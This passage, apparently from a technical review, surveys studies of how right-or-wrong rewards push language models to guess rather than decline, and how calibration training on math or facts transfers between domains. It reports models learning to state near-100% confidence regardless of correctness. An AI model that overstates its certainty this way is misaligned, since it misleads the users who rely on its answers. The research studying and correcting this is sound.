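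The pressure to guess also varies with the question. If a model declines with probability *d* and its attempts are right with probability *g*, its expected reward is (1 − *d*)*g*, so lowering *d* by one percentage point raises the expected reward by *g*/100. The pressure is strong on a math problem the model solves half the time, weak on a fact it would guess correctly 5% of the time, and absent when it never guesses right. Since reasoning training consists largely of math and code, it can cause guessing about facts only if the habit of guessing spreads to questions outside the training.

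### Fewer declined answers after training on math

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether guessing spreads. They trained four small models with a right-or-wrong reward on about 40,000 competition problems that all had answers. They then gave the models questions without answers, including math problems with missing information and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer.

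After training, every model declined to answer less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of one set of unanswerable math problems before training and 8% after. This is better evidence about the reward's effect than a comparison of released models, because the researchers tested the same models before and after a single kind of training.

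They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows how often each model declined to answer.

| Model | Unanswerable math, ordinary training | Unanswerable math, with 10% replaced | Unanswerable facts, ordinary training | Unanswerable facts, with 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
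| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable questions, even factual ones, although the new training problems were all math. The smallest model learned much less until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. Accuracy on ordinary math usually fell by a few points, but it fell by up to 10 points on one competition set.

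The tests by Shi and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. A model can often tell from a question's wording that nobody could answer it, but recognizing that it doesn't remember who won a prize requires some sense of what its own weights contain. All the answerable test questions were also math problems, so a model that declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions might have declined factual questions it could answer too.

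Still, the experiment shows that the reward and the mix of problems strongly affect how often a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from giving "I don't know" its own reward. A moderate reward greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

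### Other explanations based on the reward

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that rewarding only final answers causes hallucination in other ways. They compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts on three tests of truthfulness and report that the reasoning models hallucinated more. However, four of the six were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 without reinforcement learning of their own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

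Their theory has three parts. The first is that training is unstable when right answers are rare. If a model is right with probability *p*, most attempts teach it nothing and a few cause a large update. In their simplified model, the variance of the update relative to its squared average is:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 when *p* is 50% and 99 when *p* is 1%. Second, a model must keep trying varied answers to find the rare right one, and this randomness produces false statements. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't push it to change.

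These arguments explain why a model might fail to learn a right answer, but not why it would guess rather than decline. Noisy updates don't favor false answers over "I don't know". The third argument applies equally to a model that always declines, since that model never earns a reward either. The simpler incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe better explains the choice between guessing and declining.

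Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and R1 didn't, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps. They therefore added a reward for each step that agreed with supplied evidence, and reported fewer hallucinations and better math performance. This method needs a source to check against, which a model answering from memory doesn't have.

### When the algorithm distorts an honest reward

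Even a reward that favors honest confidence can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this happens with GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

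The researchers used a logarithmic reward to train models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed predictions to 99% when the true chance was above 50% and to 1% when it was below. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29, while two other algorithms and a version of GRPO without the division each gave 0.04 or less.

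A short calculation shows why the division matters. Suppose the true chance is 80% and the model's predictions are already close to 80%. Raising a prediction slightly increases the reward by 1/0.8 = 1.25 per unit if the event happens, and reduces it by 1/0.2 = 5 per unit if it doesn't. These effects cancel on average:

$$0.8 \times 1.25 - 0.2 \times 5 = 0$$

All the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome, so their rewards are spread four times as widely when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so the average push becomes proportional to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is positive, so the predictions keep rising. For a true chance *p*, the push is proportional to 2*p* − 1, which explains why the simulated predictions went to the extremes on either side of 50%.

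Bereket and Leskovec rewarded predicted probabilities, not right answers, so their result doesn't show that ordinary reasoning training causes overconfidence. With a right-or-wrong reward, the division changes how much each question counts, but not which of its answers become more likely. The result matters more for training that rewards confidence directly. Damani and colleagues trained this way but left the division out.

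### Results that don't fit

Zeng and colleagues often found that models trained with reinforcement learning, such as Skywork, were better calibrated than distilled ones, which suggests that the reward is not the main cause of overconfidence. Their distilled models almost never declined to answer, even though distillation uses no reward. A distilled model may, however, copy the habit of always answering from a teacher that was trained with a reward. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that models trained on traces and then with reinforcement learning gained factual accuracy.

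Right-or-wrong training on math can also lower ECE on math. The next table shows Damani and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B. The other tests combine TriviaQA and SimpleQA with three sets that aren't pure recall. The last column estimates average confidence by adding accuracy and ECE, which assumes the model is overconfident in every bin.

| Tests | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mean confidence (calculated) |
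|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math | none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| math | right-or-wrong, on math | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| other | none | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| other | right-or-wrong, on math | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 | about 1 |

The improvement on math came entirely from higher accuracy. The trained model stated nearly 100% confidence on everything, and its discrimination fell from poor to slightly below chance. On the other tests, ECE rose even though accuracy improved. But right-or-wrong training doesn't always worsen discrimination. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math with the same kind of reward, its discrimination on math improved.

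Both results are possible because the reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence. Training reinforces whatever reasoning traces lead to right answers. Confidence may become more informative as a side effect if those traces contain useful checks, or it may rise to 100% if the model learns to present every answer as settled. No experiment here distinguishes between these possibilities.

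Measured calibration also depends on how researchers ask for confidence. Damani and colleagues had the untrained model state its confidence as part of its response, but for the trained model they added a sentence to the finished answer and had the model fill in its confidence. In a parallel experiment with training on HotpotQA, this method gave an average ECE of 0.46 on other tests, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model. When they instead prompted the same trained model to analyze its uncertainty first, its ECE fell to 0.39, slightly below the untrained model's.

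## Training confidence on math and testing it on facts

If judging answers is a general skill, rewarding a model for calibrated confidence on math should also improve its calibration on facts, but so far the skill has transferred only partly. Models trained this way become less overconfident about facts but remain far too confident on hard factual questions. They get better at telling right answers from wrong ones on ordinary trivia, but results on SimpleQA are mixed. Transfer from facts to math appears to work better.

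### Calibration error before and after training

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large math dataset. They kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can grade almost perfectly, and only those that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved at most 70% of the time. As a control, they trained another copy on the same problems with the plain right-or-wrong reward.

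Wu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on DAPO-Math-17k, a widely used set of math problems. They also trained a right-or-wrong control but report its stated confidence only on math.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the newest and broadest test in *TTCL*. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with thinking mode off, on about 14,000 problems from the same collection, then tested them on five factual sets, including SimpleQA Verified and a Chinese set in the same style. They had no right-or-wrong control, so they compared the trained models with the untrained ones.

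The next table compares each model before and after calibration training on math. The share of error removed is calculated from the published figures. The values for Wu's model are smooth ECE.

| Study and model | Test | Accuracy after | ECE | Share of ECE removed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 69% | 0.47 → 0.05 | 89% | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| | TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 → 0.10 | 73% | 0.51 → 0.67 |
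| | SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 → 0.54 | 33% | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 76% | 0.330 → 0.032 | 90% | 0.787 → 0.955 |
| | BeyondAIME | 40% | 0.632 → 0.177 | 72% | 0.715 → 0.902 |
| | SimpleQA | 6% | 0.821 → 0.459 | 44% | 0.561 → 0.704 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | AMC | 79% | 0.383 → 0.131 | 66% | 0.703 → 0.865 |
| | TriviaQA | 19% | 0.789 → 0.551 | 30% | 0.660 → 0.713 |
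| | SimpleQA Verified | 2% | 0.912 → 0.623 | 32% | 0.481 → 0.662 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | AMC | 81% | 0.338 → 0.080 | 76% | 0.651 → 0.866 |
| | TriviaQA | 26% | 0.735 → 0.599 | 19% | 0.563 → 0.691 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | 3% | 0.906 → 0.768 | 15% | 0.564 → 0.591 |

(AMC is a set of 40 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, which are easier than AIME.)

Training reduced every model's calibration error by a larger share on math than on facts. Some of the improvement on math would have happened anyway, because training also made the models more accurate there. In the control from Damani and colleagues, which rewarded only correct answers, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.30 on Big-Math but rose to 0.43 on TriviaQA and 0.84 on SimpleQA. Compared with this control, the reward for honest confidence removed 83% of the error on Big-Math, 77% on TriviaQA and 36% on SimpleQA. For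 this model, the improvement on TriviaQA was almost as large as on math, and only the transfer to SimpleQA was weak.

### Confidence that stays too high

Transfer looks worse when comparing relative reductions in calibration error than when comparing absolute ones. The ECE of Wu's model fell by 0.36 on SimpleQA and by 0.30 on AIME 2024. The drop was larger on SimpleQA because the model started out far more overconfident there, where nearly all its answers are wrong.

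Even so, the model ended up badly calibrated. It got 5.8% of SimpleQA right with an ECE of 0.459, which implies a mean confidence of about 52%. Its Brier score was 0.341, worse than the score of about 0.055 it would have gotten by stating 6% confidence on every answer.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe calibration as a transferable "meta-skill" that a model can learn independently of factual knowledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration transfers poorly between kinds of questions, and cite Jang and colleagues' *Confidence is not universal* (2026), which raises the same concern. The two groups' results are fairly similar, but Wu and colleagues emphasize discrimination, which improved a good deal on SimpleQA, while Zhang and colleagues emphasize ECE.

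The more pessimistic reading is right about the level of confidence. Wu and colleagues themselves argue that assessing its own limits should be easy for a very weak model, since it can assign low confidence to every answer. By that argument, SimpleQA should have been an easy test for a model that gets 6% of the questions right.

The larger model in the study by Zhang and colleagues did worse. On AMC, its mean confidence fell from 98% to 75%, which left it slightly underconfident, since it was right 81% of the time. On SimpleQA Verified, its mean confidence fell only from 93% to 80%, although 3% of its answers were right.

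Damani's model also seems to have adjusted poorly to difficulty outside math. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, it got 90% right with an ECE of 0.34. If it was underconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 56%. On SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, the corresponding figure is 66%, so the model was apparently more confident on the benchmark it found much harder.

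Its low ECE on TriviaQA may therefore be partly luck. It got 61% of those questions right, so it would have scored well by stating 60% to 70% confidence in every answer. Damani and colleagues give a similar warning about one of their right-or-wrong models, which looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer and happened to get about 90% right.

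### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination transferred better than the level of confidence did, at least on easier facts. Damani's model rose from chance to an AUROC of 0.67 on TriviaQA, with a margin of error of about 0.02, while the right-or-wrong control stayed at 0.50. A model can't achieve that gain just because its average confidence happens to match its accuracy. The result is consistent with CALIBER, where models trained on math separated right from wrong answers at least as well on TriviaQA as on math.

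The results on SimpleQA are less clear. The AUROC of Damani's model stayed near chance, but that of Wu's model rose from 0.561 to 0.704, a gain about three quarters as large as its gain on BeyondAIME. Wu's model answers roughly 250 questions correctly on the full SimpleQA set, so the increase is too large to be noise. Accuracy can't explain the increase either, because it barely changed.

The missing control matters because part of the transfer to SimpleQA may have come from ordinary right-or-wrong training on math, not from practice at stating confidence. On AIME 2024, ordinary training raised AUROC from 0.787 to 0.877, more than half of the way to the 0.955 of the model trained for honest confidence. Damani's control suggests that this gain does not carry over to SimpleQA, where right-or-wrong training left AUROC at 0.53, but that control used a different model.

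The SimpleQA Verified results from Zhang and colleagues are too imprecise to show whether the gains transfer. The 8-billion-parameter model got 22 of 1,000 questions right before training and 28 after, and an AUROC based on so few right answers could easily be off by 0.1. Their Chinese set is more useful because it has 3,000 questions and the models got 12% to 18% of them right. AUROC there rose from 0.658 to 0.730 for the smaller model and from 0.579 to 0.676 for the larger one. These are real gains, about half as large as those on AMC.

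One of Damani's examples suggests that a model can judge a recalled name partly by how familiar it is. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (Annick Bricaud), a model trained for honest confidence answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek," noted that this was not a well-known name in oceanography, and stated 25% confidence. The right-or-wrong model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. An unfamiliar name is only weak evidence of an error, but a model can use it even when there is no derivation to check.

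Damani and colleagues also tried a variant that transferred better. Before reinforcement learning, they showed the model 500 of its own solutions along with DeepSeek-R1's analyses of their possible weaknesses. This variant reached an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.60 on SimpleQA. But on questions unrelated to math, it often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an arbitrary number in the answer field, an effect of its math training.

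Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised its average accuracy on five tests outside math from 43.8% to 49.8%, but lowered its average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of its apparent skill at spotting errors may therefore have come from errors that were unusually easy to spot.

Among Damani's math-trained methods, a separate classifier had the lowest ECE on SimpleQA, 0.11. It read solutions from the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward and estimated their chance of being correct. But its AUROC was 0.49, about what random guessing would give.

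### Why the level of confidence transfers poorly

A model can earn much of the reward for honest confidence by learning how often it succeeds on the training problems. Damani's model got 69% of Big-Math right, and stating 69% confidence on every answer would have given it a Brier score of about 0.215. The right-or-wrong control scored 0.32 and the trained model 0.18, so constant confidence could have produced about three quarters of the improvement. For Wu's model on BeyondAIME, the same calculation gives 78% of the improvement.

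This shows how much of the gain on math could come from finding a suitable average confidence, which would be far too high for SimpleQA. The models' AUROCs show that they learned more than a constant.

The way reinforcement learning explores may add to the problem, because it can only reward confidence values that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined the stated confidence of three models on math before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%, and even the wrong answers were clustered at a few high values. A model that almost never produces low confidence values has almost no chance to learn when they are right.

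Their argument treats stating a confidence as a choice among a fixed set of values. Let *π<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the model states value *i*, *u<sub>i</sub>* the expected reward for stating it, and *J* the average reward over all values. If *η<sub>i</sub>* is the network's internal score for value *i*, then training changes that score in proportion to:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

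Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence on 99.9% of attempts and 5% on the other 0.1%. If the penalty is squared error, the push toward 5% is about 0.0008. If the model already stated 5% on a tenth of its attempts, the push would be about 0.073, or 90 times as strong.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on math with Damani's reward. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. After training, accuracy was 39% lower on MinervaMath, a harder set, than on MATH-500, but mean confidence was only 10% lower. If confidence adjusts this little between two math tests, its failure to adjust enough between math and obscure facts is unsurprising.

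The flat AUROC conflicts with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who used the same base model and reward and saw AUROC on AMC rise by more than 0.2. The training algorithm may be one reason for the difference. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues and Damani and colleagues removed that division, but Wang, Luo and colleagues include it in their description of GRPO.

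Their remedy is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, which gives the model practice with the whole range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each problem and set each response's target confidence halfway between the problem's success rate and that response's own result:

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{success rate}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,z$$

Here *z* is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, right responses get a target of 60% and wrong ones 10%, so the average target across all responses is still 20%. The model trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value. It learns to state low confidence on wrong responses but copies the reasoning only from right ones. The researchers report better calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, on math and on general reasoning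 tests. This is encouraging, although general reasoning differs from factual recall.

Another of Wu's experiments suggests that some of what a model learns may be specific to derivations. The training algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward while the model is still writing. The critic's last prediction can serve as a confidence score. On BeyondAIME, its smooth ECE was only 0.061, the best in the comparison. On SimpleQA, it was 0.665, much worse than the 0.459 of the model trained to state its confidence.

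Wu and colleagues found that the critic's predictions on math fell when a contradiction appeared in the solution and rose when a check succeeded, but didn't fall at the earlier step where the mistake was made. A trace about a recalled fact contains fewer contradictions, so there may have been little to lower the critic's prediction. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was still 0.734, which suggests that its predictions helped separate correct answers from incorrect ones even though they were far too high.

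### From facts to math

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on 10,000 factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from HotpotQA, and tested it on math. On AMC, its ECE was 0.103, lower than the 0.131 for the model trained on math.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because AMC has only 40 problems and much of the math-trained model's calibration error came from underconfidence. That model answered 79% of the problems correctly, against 64% for the fact-trained model, and had a clearly better Brier score (0.134 against 0.182). On each of the five math tests, the two models' ECEs were within 0.05 of each other, but the fact-trained model's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.09 lower. Training on facts set the model's overall confidence on math about as well as training on math did, but left it somewhat worse at telling right math answers from wrong ones.

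Base accuracy could explain why transfer looks better in this direction, since the same middling confidence gives a much lower ECE on AMC than on SimpleQA. Comparing tests of similar difficulty is fairer, so the next table compares Qwen3-4B's results on the hardest math tests and the easier factual ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy after | ECE | Share of ECE removed | Mean confidence after |
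|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math | ChineseSimpleQA | 13% | 0.819 → 0.600 | 27% | 73% |
| math | TriviaQA | 19% | 0.789 → 0.551 | 30% | 75% |
| facts | AIME 2026 | 15% | 0.813 → 0.334 | 59% | 49% |
| facts | AIME 2025 | 19% | 0.807 → 0.322 | 60% | 51% |

The model started with almost the same ECE and about the same accuracy on all four tests, yet training on facts reduced ECE on math by twice as much as training on math reduced it on facts. Base accuracy therefore doesn't explain the asymmetry in these results.

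Strict grading may explain some of the models' apparent overconfidence about facts. Zhang and colleagues reported that the untrained Qwen3-8B got 24% of TriviaQA and 10% of Natural Questions right, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported 52% and 39% for the same model without thinking. Zhang and colleagues used samples of 200 questions, but sampling error can't produce a difference that large. The most likely cause is that their grader was stricter and rejected right answers with different wording. After math training, the larger model's mean confidence on TriviaQA was 86%, which is 60 points too high if 26% of its answers were right, but 34 points too high if 52% were.

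If the grading didn't cause the asymmetry, it fits the checking explanation. A model that has learned from factual questions to report low confidence when it has doubts can do the same in math, where its doubts are often well founded. But if it learned from math to rely on failed checks, it will find fewer of them when it recalls a wrong name or date.

The success rate during training could matter too. The untrained Qwen3-4B got only 10% to 16% of such factual questions right, so the reward mostly penalized high confidence. But the fact-trained model did not state low confidence on everything. Its stated confidence averaged 73% on MATH-500, where it was right 80% of the time, and 49% on AIME 2026.

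Experiments by Damani and colleagues also favor training on something other than math. Besides the math-trained model, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples.

| Test | ECE, trained on math | ECE, trained on HotpotQA | AUROC, trained on math | AUROC, trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
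| GSM8K | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The HotpotQA model discriminated better than the math model on all four tests, including math. Its ECE was higher on math but lower on facts. Practice at noticing missing evidence may be more general than practice at judging derivations, and it resembles what a model has to do when it can't recall a fact. However, the two models also had different prompts. The HotpotQA prompt asked for a list of specific uncertainties, while the math prompt asked only for an analysis of confidence.

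The written analysis explains only part of the HotpotQA model's better calibration. When the researchers told the model to skip the analysis, its average ECE on six other tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still far below the 0.46 of the right-or-wrong control.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) report the strongest transfer from facts to math in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, but the transfer depends on the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and tested it on GSM8K. The model first answered each question. In a separate step, the only one that training affected, it reflected briefly and estimated its chance of being wrong.

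They compared two rewards. One was the squared error between the estimate and the actual result. The other rewarded the model for matching a target based on how much its answers varied. To compute it, they sampled several answers to each question, measured how similar the answers were in meaning, and calculated an entropy from the eigenvalues *λ<sub>i</sub>* of the resulting similarity matrix:

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

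If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If *N* answers have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is 1/*N* and the entropy is log *N*. The researchers then used questions with known answers to convert each entropy into a probability of error.

| Method | Facts: ECE | Facts: AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | GSM8K: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained, number only | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
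| untrained, with reflection | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| trained on squared error | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| trained on entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

With the squared-error reward, ECE on GSM8K was no better than before training and worse than with reflection alone. With the entropy target, it was almost perfect. The two models discriminated equally well, so the difference in ECE comes entirely from their level of confidence. Jenane and colleagues don't report accuracy on GSM8K, and they tested only one math set. The entropy-trained model may have learned something general about its own consistency, or its usual confidence may happen to match its accuracy on GSM8K. Testing it on a second math set on which its accuracy differs would help distinguish these explanations.

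### Learning from agreement on unlabeled questions

If confidence learned on math doesn't carry over to factual questions, a developer can retrain the model on those questions, but someone normally has to supply the right answers. Zhang and colleagues propose test-time calibration learning (TTCL), which uses agreement between samples instead.

The model answers each question 32 times, stating a confidence each time. The most common answer counts as right for the purpose of training. The target confidence for any answer *a* to question *x* is the share of samples that gave it:

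$$q(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a]$$

If 20 of the 32 samples name one person and 8 name another, the target is 62.5% for the first and 25% for the second. The model loses reward in proportion to the squared difference between its stated confidence and the target for its answer. Zhang and colleagues apply the two rewards to different parts of the response so that a poor confidence estimate doesn't discourage good reasoning.

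Agreement also has a consistency that stated confidence lacks, because the shares of the same 32 samples that give each answer can't add up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found that when a model gave several different answers to the same question, its stated confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, especially on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

The next table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues applied TTCL to the math-trained Qwen3-8B, separately for each factual set.

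| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13% → 15% | 0.730 → 0.290 | 0.658 → 0.863 | 86% → 44% |
| TriviaQA | 26% → 29% | 0.599 → 0.426 | 0.691 → 0.823 | 86% → 72% |
| ChineseSimpleQA | 18% → 21% | 0.640 → 0.225 | 0.676 → 0.771 | 82% → 43% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 3% → 4% | 0.768 → 0.270 | 0.591 → 0.712 | 80% → 31% |

The model's confidence fell to a more accurate level, and its discrimination, or how well its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones, also improved. Its answers contained information about which facts it knew, but training on math had not taught it to use that information.

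Calibration was much worse without the graded target. Treating the majority answer as right and every other answer as wrong gave an untrained Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.751 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.190 for TTCL.

They also applied TTCL to models without the math training, so the results can be compared to see whether that training helped. Four factual datasets appear in both experiments, giving eight comparisons across the two model sizes. After TTCL, the math-trained model had the higher AUROC in seven of the eight, but the lower ECE in only three. Math training seems to have made the models' confidence scores slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but no closer to their accuracy. Most of these differences are small, and the study lists two different ECEs, 0.367 and 0.244, for what appears to be the same model and method on HotpotQA.

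These results come from the same questions the models trained on. The models never saw the right answers, but they went through each factual set ten times, so they could have memorized which questions deserved low confidence without getting better at judging new ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the adapted models' accuracy held up well on other subjects, but they did not test calibration there. Adapting a model on one half of TriviaQA and testing it on the other half would show whether it had learned anything general about its factual knowledge.

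Like any confidence based on agreement, TTCL's target is misleading when a model keeps making the same mistake. The method's mathematical guarantee accounts for this with *ε*, the average difference between an answer's share of the samples and its true probability of being right. For any way of assigning confidence, the squared error that TTCL minimizes differs from the error it should minimize by at most 2*ε*, so the guarantee is useful only when agreement tracks accuracy.

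Training can make repeated mistakes worse. As the model learns to favor its most common answer, that answer becomes more common, which raises the target confidence again. Zhang and colleagues show four AIME problems on which this loop drove Qwen3-4B toward a wrong answer at nearly 100% confidence. To slow the loop, they base the targets on a stored record of earlier samples and replace only 1% of the record after each pass through the questions. After ten passes, about 90% of each target still comes from answers the model gave before TTCL began. This keeps the model's growing agreement with itself from quickly raising the targets, but it can't correct a false fact that the model repeated from the start.
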